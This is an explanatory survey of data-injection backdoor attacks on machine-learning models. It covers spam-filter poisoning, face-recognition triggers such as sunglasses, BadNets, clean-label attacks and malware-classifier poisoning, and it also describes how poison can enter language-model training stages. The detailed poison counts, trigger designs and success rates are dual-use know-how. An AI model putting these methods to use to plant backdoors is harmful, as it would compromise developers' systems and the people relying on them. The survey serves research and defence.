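# Backdoor attacks that add fabricated samples to training data

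## What data injection is and how a backdoor is learned

In a data-injection backdoor attack, the attacker fabricates examples, called poison samples, and adds them to a machine-learning model's training data. A model trained on the combined data behaves normally on almost all inputs. When an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, the model gives the output the attacker chose. For example, a face-recognition system might identify a stranger as a member of staff, or a coding assistant might write insecure code. The backdoor is the learned rule that links the trigger to the output. The term comes from software security, where a backdoor is hidden code that lets an intruder get past the login, for instance with a secret password.

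*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations on neural networks to 2017. The attacks are a practical worry because training data are so open. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who build datasets often invite contributions from outsiders, whom conventional computer security keeps away from a system. Without breaking into anything, an attacker can leave material on the web for crawlers to collect, or send it straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter.

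### Adding samples, editing them and tampering with the model

Write D for the clean training set and P for the attacker's samples. Under data injection the developer trains on

D′ = D ∪ P

and every member of D stays as it was. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, define their attack on face recognition in this form and add the condition that P is much smaller than D. Nothing about the training procedure changes. The developer minimises the usual loss, the measure of the model's error, over the whole of D′. Guo and colleagues write that loss as two sums, one over the clean samples, from which the model learns its proper task, and one over the poison samples, from which it learns the backdoor. The developer therefore installs the backdoor without knowing it.

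Data injection is one form of data poisoning, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines as control over part of the training data through "either inserting or modifying training samples". Both methods can produce a backdoor, but they require different access. To insert samples, an attacker needs only a data pipeline that accepts contributions. To edit an existing record, the attacker needs write access to the place that holds it or to the source from which the developer will copy it. Changing only the labels, for example from "dog" to "parrot" on unaltered photographs, requires influence over the annotation. Tampering with the model itself requires still more, either access to its weights or training code, or control of the training, which an outside firm has when a customer hires it to train the model. Such a firm can even choose a loss function that makes the backdoor easier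 to implant.

Published experiments often simulate injection by editing existing samples. Researchers usually have a standard dataset at hand, and it is easiest to pick some of its samples, put the trigger on them and change their labels. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical backdoor attack this way, with a yellow sticker as the trigger. Editing produces a smaller dataset than injection does, with fewer clean samples. For example, if 5,000 samples in a set of 50,000 images are replaced with poison, the set still has 50,000 images, of which 10% are poison and 45,000 are clean. Injecting 5,000 poison samples instead gives 55,000 images, of which 9.1% are poison, and keeps all 50,000 clean images. With 50 poison samples, the two rates are practically the same.

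Even at the same poisoning rate, it can matter whether the clean originals stay in the training set. With replacement, the model never trains on the plain versions of the altered photographs. With injection, the training set may contain both versions if the attacker worked from copies of public images: the plain dog labelled "dog", and the same dog with a sticker labelled "parrot". The two images differ only in the sticker, so the pair isolates the trigger, while the plain copy also reinforces the correct label for ordinary dogs. Which effect is larger will depend on the model and the data. Replacement also assumes that the simulated attacker can see the training set, which a real outsider may not be able to do. Chen and colleagues avoided this assumption by making their poison samples from images set apart from the training data.

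### Poisoning before backdoors

Data injection predates backdoor attacks. A Bayesian spam filter learns which words mark a message as spam from a user's mail, and anyone can add to that mail by sending a message. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, describes experiments from 2004 in which adding common English words to spam made the SpamBayes filter less accurate, while the CRM114 filter was very resistant. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006 for software that writes signatures of computer worms and to 2008 for spam filters. The dates may differ because some of the 2004 work was about getting messages past filters that had already been trained.

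The 2008 experiment was a plain case of injection. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, took 10,000 messages from a public collection, half of them spam, and added attack messages that consisted of very long lists of ordinary words. The filter learned from these messages as spam, which they were. SpamBayes starts from a raw score for each word w:

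P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. If a word occurs in 100 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam, its score is 0. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to about 0.5, where 1 means that a word appears only in spam. The attack raises the scores of tens of thousands of words at once. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, the most effective practical word list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A user would rather turn off such a filter than keep using it, and spam would then get through.

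This attack had no trigger. It caused errors across all legitimate mail, and the victim would notice within a day. Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, meant to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills the attack mail with words that the message will probably contain. With 300 attack messages and only 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target messages.

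Cinà and colleagues call poisoning "indiscriminate" if it lowers accuracy in general and "targeted" if it changes the answer for a particular test input. In a targeted attack on an image classifier, for example, the attacker alters training images so that the network's internal representation of them is close to that of one chosen photograph, which the network then misclassifies. A backdoor, by contrast, leaves general accuracy intact and works on any input to which someone can add the trigger, including inputs that did not exist when the attacker made the poison. The attacker usually has to act twice, first to poison the training data and later to add the trigger to an input. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The attacker can skip the second step if ordinary users supply the trigger themselves, for instance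 by naming a product in a question to a chatbot.

### What the attacker knows and can do

A threat model sets out what an attacker can and cannot do, and an attack result means little without one. For data injection, it mainly covers what the attacker knows, how many samples they can add, who labels those samples, and what checks the samples must pass.

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, black-box attackers know almost nothing, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, assumed an attacker who knows the training algorithm and often something about the training set, because they thought it safer to overestimate an opponent. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor its data.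 A simple backdoor requires almost no knowledge of the model, because the poison samples only have to pair a trigger with an output. Knowledge matters more when the attacker wants to compute a trigger that people cannot see, because the computation requires the target model or a substitute for it.

Early and later work differ most in the number of samples the attacker is assumed to add. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier studies mostly assumed that the attacker could supply a significant share of the data, for example 20%. In a training set of 600,000 images, that would mean 120,000 or more. A single dishonest employee could not slip in that many, but could slip in a few dozen. Whether to state the limit as a number or as a share is an empirical question, and for language models the number can matter more.

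Guo and colleagues distinguish corrupted-label attacks, in which the attacker labels the poisoned samples, from clean-label attacks, in which the legitimate trainer labels them and the poison has to work with correct labels. Attacks on spam filters fall between the two, because the attacker doesn't choose the label but knows that attack mail will count as spam. Plain text for a language model has no separate label. The model learns to predict each piece of a document from what came before it, so whoever writes the document supplies both the input and the answer.

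The checks vary most from one setting to another, and experimenters often leave them out. A contribution may have to get past a human reviewer, an automatic quality filter, or a step that removes duplicates, or there may be no check at all. Guo and colleagues require poison samples in a realistic attack to look like clean ones. They note that a wrong label is usually easy to spot, so a corrupted-label attack tends to assume that the trainer does not inspect the data or that the share of poison is too small for anyone to come across it. Nelson and colleagues set aside the possibility that a user might inspect the training mail. A high success rate under that assumption is evidence about what a model learns from poison already in its data, but not about whether the poison would have got in.

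### Terms and measures

The following terms recur in almost every experiment.

- Trigger: the pattern, phrase or feature that activates the backdoor.
- Target label or target behaviour: the class, text or action that the attacker wants the trigger to produce.
- Attack success rate: the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target label or behaviour.
- Accuracy on clean inputs: the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. The useful comparison is with a model that learned from D alone.
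- Poison count: the number of poison samples, |P|.
- Poisoning rate: poison as a share of all training data, |P| / (|D| + |P|).

Guo and colleagues compute the attack success rate on test inputs from every class except the target class. Including the target class would inflate the rate. For example, in a test set with ten equal classes, an unpoisoned model that correctly classifies the target-class inputs would already score about 10%. Chen and colleagues also measure how often a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, produces the target label. This rate should be near zero, because otherwise someone might activate the backdoor by accident and discover it.

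The poisoning rate depends on the unit used to measure it. In the spam experiment, the 204 attack messages were 2% of all messages. But each contained a whole vocabulary, and with the most effective list, they held about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the entire original dataset. Measured in tokens, the poisoning rate was about 86%. The rate within a class can also be far higher than the overall rate. If 1,000 poison samples with the same target label are added to a million images divided equally into 1,000 classes, they make up 0.1% of the dataset and half of the target class.

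### How the rule forms

A very small model is enough to show the mechanism. A logistic classifier adds up its input features, each multiplied by a learned weight, to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose that it gives ordinary inputs a score of −4 for the target class, which is a probability of 1.8%. Now let one more feature, t, equal 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, with weight w:

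s = −4 + w · t

Only poison samples contain the trigger. In every clean sample t is 0, so w · t is also 0 and the sample has no effect on how training adjusts w. The poison samples all have t = 1 and carry the target label. While w is 0, the model gives that label a probability of 1.8%, which is a large error on each poison sample. Training reduces the error by raising w. Because no sample lowers w, it keeps growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights offsets the reduction in error. If w ends at 7, a triggered input scores 3, which is a probability of 95%, while an input without the trigger still scores −4.

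The attack works largely because the trigger is rare in clean data. If 1,000 clean samples from other classes also had the feature, alongside 50 poison samples, the best-fitting prediction for inputs with t = 1 would be the share of target labels among them, which is 50 in 1,050, or 4.8%. A weight of about 1 would produce this low probability, and the attack would fail. Attackers therefore favour patterns that clean data hardly ever contain.

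Poison samples also contain ordinary features, so in a real model they slightly shift the weights of those features, though the far more numerous clean samples counteract this. A neural network also doesn't start with a trigger feature and must learn one in its inner layers. Cinà and colleagues note that this assumes the model is flexible enough to learn both the original task and the backdoor, which large networks generally are.

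The toy model also shows why a test on clean data cannot reveal the backdoor. Every clean input has t = 0, so the extra term vanishes and the poisoned classifier gives each input the same score as the clean classifier would. A larger test set does not help unless some of its inputs contain the trigger, and the tester does not know what to look for. Poisoned neural networks come close to matching clean ones on clean data. Guo and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2017 on recognising handwritten digits. In one, Gu and colleagues added a small pixel pattern to 10% of the training images, which gave the attack a success rate above 99% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.17%. In the other, Liu and colleagues added mislabelled printed 4s to the handwritten digits, so that the typeface served as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1.4%, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, and accuracy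 on clean digits was 97.72%, against 97.97% for a clean model. A developer with no clean model for comparison would have no reason to find the lower figure suspicious.

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence for spam filters that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects any message that makes the filter noticeably less accurate on a sample of known mail. In a small trial, the defence caught all the long word lists and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect attack mail aimed at a single expected message, because that message had not yet arrived and so was not in the sample. Such a test misses backdoor poison for the same reason, unless the sample happens to include the trigger.

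### The training stages of a language model

Developers often train an image classifier on one labelled dataset, but they train a language model in stages, and an attacker might supply data at each stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large corpus mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers to instructions. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward based on the result. The amount of data falls steeply after pretraining, so a given poison count is a much larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a web corpus. But a backdoor from an early stage has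 to last through all later training. Its persistence is how much of it remains after further training on clean data. Goldblum and colleagues already describe attacks on pretraining data whose effects outlast clean fine-tuning.

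## Photographs added to a face-recognition training set

The first backdoor experiments on neural networks used image classifiers. Chen and colleagues imagined an office building where face recognition replaces staff badges. An attacker wants the door camera to identify them as an employee with access to most rooms. The attacker, or someone they control, works on the team that collects the training photographs and can add a few dozen labelled images without seeing the rest of the data or knowing the model.

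### Two kinds of key

Chen and colleagues call the trigger a key, and the simplest key is a single photograph. The attacker picks a picture of a face, makes a few slightly different copies and labels each one with the target person's name. To make a copy, the attacker adds a random number between −5 and 5 to every colour value in the picture, on a scale from 0 to 255. People can't see the difference between the copies, but the model receives each one as a different input. This noise simulates the small differences between cameras.

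The other kind of key is a pattern that works on any face, such as a cartoon, an image of random noise or a pair of glasses. It requires more samples, because the model has to learn that the pattern decides the label whoever is in the picture. Chen and colleagues first blended the pattern into the whole photograph:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

Here x is an ordinary photograph, k is a pattern image of the same size, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pattern. If α is 0.2, a photograph pixel of brightness 100 blended with a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 0.2 · 200 + 0.8 · 100 = 120.

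Nobody can stand in front of a camera with a cartoon blended over the entire scene. The accessory version therefore changes only the pixels that an object would cover:

x′ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ where the accessory covers pixel (i, j)

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ everywhere else

A third version combines the two by applying the blend αkᵢⱼ + (1 − α)xᵢⱼ only to the covered pixels. This lets the attacker use a small α, such as 0.2, in the poison images, so a person looking through the data will probably miss the glasses. At the door the attacker wears the real glasses, which are opaque, so α is 1.

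A model that has learned to react to a faint pattern generally reacts more strongly to a clear one. The logistic classifier from the previous section roughly shows why. If the trigger feature equals α instead of 1, the score is s = −4 + w · α. For a poison image with α = 0.2 to score 3, the weight w has to grow to 35. An input with α = 1 then scores 31, a probability of almost 100%, while an input with α = 0.1 scores −0.5, a probability of 38%. Neural networks are not linear, but measurements on them show the same trend. When Chen and colleagues added 115 images with a random-noise pattern at strength 0.2, the attack succeeded on 1.83% of test images at strength 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5.

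The best strength for training depends on the pattern. At 0.2, a Hello Kitty cartoon was plainly visible, like a watermark, whereas the random noise was still hard to see. But 115 images with the cartoon at a training strength of only 0.02 produced an 83% success rate at a test strength of 0.2.

### The data and the two models

The photographs came from YouTube Aligned Face, a public set of video frames of 1,595 people. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They split these into sets for training, making poison and testing, with ten test images per person. The poison photographs were separate from the training images, but many probably came from the same videos. They also had the same cropping and alignment, so they resembled the training images more closely than an outsider's own pictures would.

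One of the two models, DeepID, is a small network of nine layers that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch on images of 47 by 55 pixels. The other, VGG-Face, has 38 layers, and its developers had already trained it on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept its first 37 layers unchanged and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned set. Because the poison cannot affect the earlier layers, this simulates a defender with a large supply of clean data. Both systems chose one of the 1,283 known people, or returned "not sure" if the highest probability was 0.85 or less. Without poison, DeepID identified 97.83% of the test images correctly and VGG-Face 99.56%.

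### How many images the attack needed

With the single-photograph key, five poison samples were enough for the attack to succeed. In ten repetitions with DeepID, the model identified the key photograph and all 20 new noisy copies of it as the target. The copies differed from the key by at most 5 steps out of 255 in each colour value, so the experiment shows that the model had learned one particular picture. It does not show that the model would also identify a new photograph of the same face, in other light and with another expression, as the target.

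The pattern keys needed more samples. The table gives the number of poisoned samples at which each attack reached about 90% success or more. The sunglasses are purple and medium-sized.

| Key | DeepID | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Single photograph | 5 samples: 100% | 5 samples: 100% |
| Cartoon, strength 0.05 in training and 0.2 in testing | 230 samples: 95.70% | 1,154 samples: 92.70% |
| Random noise, strength 0.2 in training and 0.5 in testing | 115 samples: 97.43% | 11 samples: 99.86% |
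| Opaque sunglasses | 57 samples: about 90% | 230 samples: 93.13% |
| Sunglasses, strength 0.2 in training and opaque in testing | 57 samples: above 90% | 1,154 samples: 95.12% |

In the experiments with glasses, DeepID's accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, about the same as without poison. Accuracy fell noticeably only when the training set included a very large number of poison images with a blended pattern. For example, it fell to 95.59% with 1,154 images that contained the cartoon at strength 0.02. At that strength, a poison image is almost an ordinary photograph with the wrong name, which may be why the model also made mistakes on ordinary photographs.

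The figure of 57 also depends on the glasses. When the poison images showed faint black-framed reading glasses instead, 57 samples gave a success rate of 7.25% with a large pair, and 115 samples gave 22.13% with a medium pair. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 samples, the success rate exceeded 90% for every pair they tried.

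Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, used the same face collection and model design but tested more accessories. They trained 50 networks, adding 500 poison images for each, with different hats, masks, bow ties, sunglasses and false moustaches as triggers. The attack's success rate averaged 99.19%, and the lowest was 87.24%. Clean accuracy averaged 98.34%, slightly above the 97.86% of an unpoisoned network.

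VGG-Face was harder to attack with some triggers and easier with others. Its fixed layers had learned to pick out features that distinguish one face from another. Glasses don't do that, so these layers may have passed on little information about a faint pair. Random noise is unlike anything in a collection of faces and may have produced an unusual internal signal, which the last layer could learn from 11 examples. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results show that clean pretraining is an unreliable defence, because its effect depends on the trigger the attacker chooses.

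### How diluted the poison was

Fifty-seven images among 600,000 is a very small share:

57 / (600,000 + 57) ≈ 0.0095%

But all 57 carried the same name, so their share of that person's images, which Guo and colleagues call the class poisoning ratio, was much higher. Raj and colleagues counted 599,967 images of the 1,283 people, an average of about 470 each. If the target person is average, the ratio is

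57 / (470 + 57) ≈ 10.8%

The real figure was probably a little higher, because Chen and colleagues had set some of each person's images aside. It also varied widely, since some people had far more photographs than others. A target with only 100 images would have a ratio of 57 / 157, or 36%.

How well the attack is hidden depends on where a reviewer looks. Checking photographs at random would turn up, on average, fewer than one poison image per 10,000, but a reviewer who opened the target's own folder would find another person's face in about one picture in nine.

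The class share also determined how often the model trained on the poison. Because some people had many more images than others, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person in every round of training, 115,470 in all. For an average target, about 10 of the 90 would be poison. Training lasted 450 rounds, so the model would process each poison image about 77 times. If the dataset had contained twice as many other people, each round would still have included about 10 poison images, although the overall poisoning rate would have halved. For a target with 100 photographs, each round would include about 33 poison images. Balanced sampling therefore keeps other classes from diluting the poison, and makes people with few photographs easier to impersonate. The 0.01% poisoning rate in this experiment is not a threshold for other datasets.

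### Other glasses

Chen and colleagues tested their poisoned models with wrong keys, such as a different pair of sunglasses. The models identified none of these inputs as the target, even without the 0.85 threshold.

Raj and colleagues were developing a way to find an unknown trigger, and searched each backdoored network with a collection of 50 accessories. The collection included objects similar to the attackers', such as a different model of red sunglasses, but none of the actual triggers. In 92% of the networks, the search found an accessory that made the network identify more than 80% of faces as the target. Often this accessory differed from the real trigger in type or colour. The search chose the position and size of each object, which a person who happens to own similar glasses would not do. Still, a network can learn a broader trigger than the object in the poison images, and the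 2017 experiment tested too few wrong keys to rule that out.

Raj and colleagues also checked every identity in ten unpoisoned networks. In about half of them, some accessory made the network identify more than 80% of faces as the same person. An accessory with this effect is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that anyone poisoned the data.

### Real glasses in front of a camera

To test the attack with real glasses, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles in sunglasses and again in reading glasses. They trained a separate model for each friend, poisoning it with the 20 photographs of the other four friends in the same glasses and up to 180 digitally edited images. They then tested the model on the friend's own five photographs, so it had never trained on that face. Edited images alone were not enough for this attack to work.

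With sunglasses, two of the five friends reached 100% success after 40 poison samples, while the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. Reading glasses worked less well, but with 80 samples every friend succeeded in at least 20% of photographs. These percentages are coarse because each friend had only five photographs, so 20% is one picture. The physical attacks worked about as well on VGG-Face as on DeepID.

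Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, called these results mixed and ran a larger study. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. When poison photographs made up 25% of the training set, attacks using six of the seven objects succeeded at least 98% of the time on a VGG16 network. This poisoning rate is far higher than 0.01%, but the dataset contained only about 430 clean training images, so 25% was about 140 poison photographs, close to the counts in the 2017 experiment.

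The earrings reached only 69%, and they also lowered accuracy on clean images. Wenger and colleagues traced the failure to the earrings' position, since face-recognition models rely on the centre of the face. When they edited the pictures to move the sunglasses or the bandana off the face, those triggers also became much weaker. Chen and colleagues had named earrings as a possible key but had tested only glasses.

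Wenger and colleagues also found that an attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the object. They digitally added sunglasses and bandanas to the training images, and the real objects then activated the backdoor about as well as the digital ones did. This conflicts with the earlier finding that edited images had to be mixed with real ones. The results may differ because the glasses in Chen and colleagues' edited images were faint. Their attacks with opaque glasses worked better on real photographs.

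### Three defences that failed

Besides clean pretraining, Chen and colleagues tried two checks on the data. One was to look for names with too many images. This did not help, because the number of images per name already varied widely before the attack.

The other check averaged all the training images and removed the 5% of photographs that differed most from that average, pixel by pixel. It removed around 30,000 photographs but none of the poison images from either the single-photograph attack or the attack with faint glasses. This is unsurprising, since a poison image is an ordinary face with at most a slight change. The check also ignored the labels, which were the most suspicious thing about the poison images. None of the three defences compared a photograph with others under the same name. Researchers later developed statistical detectors that compare images within a class, but the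 ones Wenger and colleagues tried performed poorly when the trigger was a physical object.

### BadNets and the dishonest trainer

Earlier in 2017, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg) had studied a more powerful attacker, who trains a network for a customer or offers a trained one for download. The customer tests the network on private images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough.

Such an attacker could alter the weights directly, but Gu and colleagues mostly injected fabricated samples into the training data. They copied a share of the training images, put a trigger on the copies, and added them with false labels. This requires access to the training set, which Chen and colleagues' attacker never has. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to change settings such as the step size to make training work, which someone who only contributes data cannot do.

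In Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, some filters in the backdoored network's first layer had specialised in the trigger. Their experiments on American traffic signs revealed no such filters, but three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger was either a small square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned networks read between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, against 90% for an unpoisoned network, but the loss can be larger in a single class. With the bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95%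 confidence.

Gu and colleagues then acted as a customer adapting the American network to Swedish signs. They kept the early layers and retrained the last three on clean Swedish images. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network adapted from one without a backdoor. The backdoor had partly survived, since the trigger caused more errors but no longer led to one chosen answer. Gu and colleagues could strengthen it by multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20, which lowered accuracy to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger. An attacker who only adds data cannot change the weights this way. Goldblum and colleagues report that retraining all layers, instead of only the last ones, virtually eliminates a basic backdoor of this kind.

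### The attacker's labels

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Goldblum and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 2017 face experiments, describe the target as a simplified face-recognition system. Chen and colleagues had already dropped BadNets' assumption that the attacker controls training, and Wenger and colleagues later ran attacks without adding the trigger digitally.

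All three studies still let the attacker choose the labels, which made the attacks easy. If a photograph of one person is labelled with another's name, the face doesn't match the name, and the model can reduce its error only by relying on the glasses or memorising the picture. An insider who labels the photographs could mount such an attack, but someone who only uploads pictures for the company to label could not. Faint blending doesn't solve this problem, because it hides the glasses but leaves the wrong face visible.

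Later researchers therefore looked for poisoned samples that an honest annotator would label as the attacker wants. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes such an attack on software that checks whether a camera is pointed at a live person or a picture of one. The attacker invisibly embeds features of a chosen fake in photographs of live faces, so a reviewer would see an ordinary live face and correctly label it "live".

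## Injected samples that carry correct labels

An attacker who cannot choose the labels must make poisoned samples that work with correct ones. Even an attacker who can choose them may prefer correct labels, because a wrong label can reveal the attack. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet that is full of hate speech but labeled "no hate speech".

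In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry measured how easily a reviewer could find poison images in a training set. They put 100 poison images, most of them plainly mislabelled, into a training set of 50,000. They trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to rank the training set by loss, which is high when the classifier assigns a low probability to an image's label. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poison, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random selection of 300.

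### Why plain correct labels fail

An attacker can keep the labels correct by adding the trigger to pictures that really belong to the target class and submitting those. This worked poorly when Turner and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as birds, dogs and frogs. Their trigger was a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner. Even when a quarter of the target class (1,250 images) had the trigger, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, whereas about 75 images were enough when the labels were wrong.

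The logistic classifier from the first section shows why. The ordinary features of a mislabelled poison sample gave a score of −4 for the target class, and training raised the trigger's weight w to make up the difference. Suppose the ordinary features of a correctly labelled sample give a score of +4, which is a probability of 98.2%. Each training step raises w in proportion to the error, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the target class. When w is 0, the error is 0.982 for the mislabelled sample and 0.018 for the correctly labelled one, so the correctly labelled sample at first raises w about 55 times more slowly.

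The gap widens as w grows. At w = 3, the remaining error is 0.73 for the mislabelled sample and 0.0009 for the correctly labelled one. If all other weights stay fixed, w needs about 2,200 times as much training on correctly labelled samples as on mislabelled ones to reach 7, the value at which the trigger gave an ordinary input a 95% probability of the target label. The trigger occurs only with the target label in both cases, but the model barely learns this link from correctly labelled samples because it can already predict their labels without the trigger.

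### Making the images harder to classify

Turner and colleagues therefore altered the poison images so that a model could no longer infer the label from their ordinary features, although a person would still see the right class. In the logistic example, lowering a correctly labelled sample's score from +4 to −4 makes it as effective as a mislabelled one.

One method used a generative adversarial network, a model G that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. The attacker searches for a code z₁ that approximately reproduces a picture from the target class and a code z₂ that does the same for a picture from another class. A mixture of the two codes gives a new image:

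x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

The number τ sets how far the image moves towards the wrong class. For a frog image moved towards a horse, τ = 0 gives the frog and τ = 1 gives the horse. Turner and colleagues used τ = 0.2.

The other method used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that cause a model to misclassify it. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise L(x′, y, θ) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

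Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss and θ the weights of a model. An attacker usually changes images this way to fool a finished model, but Turner and colleagues changed training images, before adding the trigger. They computed the changes on a separate model, because the attacker has no access to the developer's model and such changes often work on other models too. The limit ε was 300, measured as Euclidean distance with colour values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of this size, spread evenly, would alter each value by 300 / √3,072, or about 5.4.

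With this second method, 75 correctly labelled images produced a success rate above 50% for half of the ten classes. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change, except when Turner and colleagues altered all 5,000 images of the target class. The model then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every clean image of that class. An attacker who only adds samples could not cause this, because the clean images would remain in the training set.

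To check the explanation, Turner and colleagues measured the loss on the poison images throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss was about as low as on clean images, or lower, when the trigger was present but stayed high when it was absent, so the model was relying on the trigger to classify these images.

However, making the poison images hard to classify is not enough. The generated images worked less well than the adversarial ones, perhaps because they were blurry. If an image has few clear features, the model can classify it using even a weak link between trigger and label, and a weak link fails later when the trigger is added to a sharp photograph of something else. An adversarial image contains features of a wrong class, so the trigger has to outweigh them during training, just as it must when the attacker uses the backdoor. In an experiment with random noise, adding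 a little to the poison images strengthened the attack and adding a lot weakened it, which supports this explanation.

Larger changes made the attacks stronger but the labels less plausible. Turner and colleagues limited the size of the changes by looking at the images, and found that every image they inspected was consistent with its label. The claim that the labels were correct therefore depends on their own judgement.

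### A less visible trigger

A black-and-white square in the corner would still look odd to a reviewer. Turner and colleagues made it fainter by adding a fixed amount to the image's pixel values where the pattern is white and subtracting it where the pattern is black. They tried amounts of 16, 32 and 64 out of 255, with "dog" as the target class. The fainter triggers failed with 75 poison images but worked with 300.

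The attacker can use a stronger trigger after training, as with the faint glasses in the face-recognition experiment. In every case where the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full pattern raised the rate to nearly 100%.

Developers often train on randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each image, which can move the corner pattern or cut it off. This made the trigger almost useless. When Turner and colleagues repeated the pattern in all four corners, the attack worked again, and it worked better with cropping and mirroring than without. They suggest that the extra variation makes the classification task harder, which makes the model more likely to rely on the trigger.

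The complete attack, with faint patterns in four corners, succeeded with 300 or more poison images. Three hundred images is 6% of the target class and 0.6% of the dataset, about four times as many as the attack with wrong labels needed. The attacker also needed more knowledge, since Turner and colleagues mostly assumed one who knows the model's architecture and training procedure and has similar data. They also tested a weaker attacker, who computed the changes to the images on a different type of network trained on other photographs. This attack worked less well, but still much better than using unaltered images with correct labels.

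### Shared malware feeds

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a good malware classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and that antivirus companies get many of them from shared platforms where anyone can upload a file. The platform runs a set of antivirus engines on each upload, and their verdicts become the labels. An attacker cannot control these verdicts, but can upload harmless files, which the engines will correctly label as benign.

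The classifiers in this study receive each file as a list of measured features, and the trigger is a combination of values for several of them. The attacker uploads many harmless files with this combination. Hardly any malware in the training set has it, so the classifier can learn that the combination means "benign". The attacker later gives new malware the same combination.

Severi and colleagues chose the trigger features with SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction. They chose the values for those features in two ways. The first picks each value separately from those that are rare or only weakly indicate the class, so that few other files contradict the association the model is meant to learn. The second, which they call the combined strategy, picks values that already occur together in real benign files, so that the poisoned files resemble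 ordinary ones.

Unlike a pattern in the corner of a photograph, these triggers overwrite features that the classifier already uses. With the separately chosen values, an unpoisoned neural network often failed to recognise the harmless files as benign, so the trigger itself created the difficulty that Turner and colleagues had to add. The combined strategy hardly changed how well the network recognised benign files, but still worked well when the attacker could change any feature, so an attack with correct labels can work even if the samples aren't difficult to classify. Part of the effect may also come directly from the trigger, because values typical of benign files can make malware look more harmless even to an unpoisoned classifier.

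Most of the experiments used EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. Severi and colleagues attacked a four-layer neural network and LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees. They also used 10,000 PDF files and about 129,000 Android apps. The table shows the share of trigger-carrying malware that the poisoned classifier still detected, counting only malware that the clean classifier had recognised.

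| Files and trigger | Classifier | Poisoning rate | Malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 8 features of any kind | LightGBM | 1% | under 3% |
| Windows, 32 features of any kind | Neural network | 1% | about 5% |
| Windows, 17 editable features, rare values | LightGBM | 1% | 59% |
| Windows, 17 editable features, rare values | Neural network | 1% | 41% |
| PDF, 30 editable features | Random forest | 1.5% | 21% |
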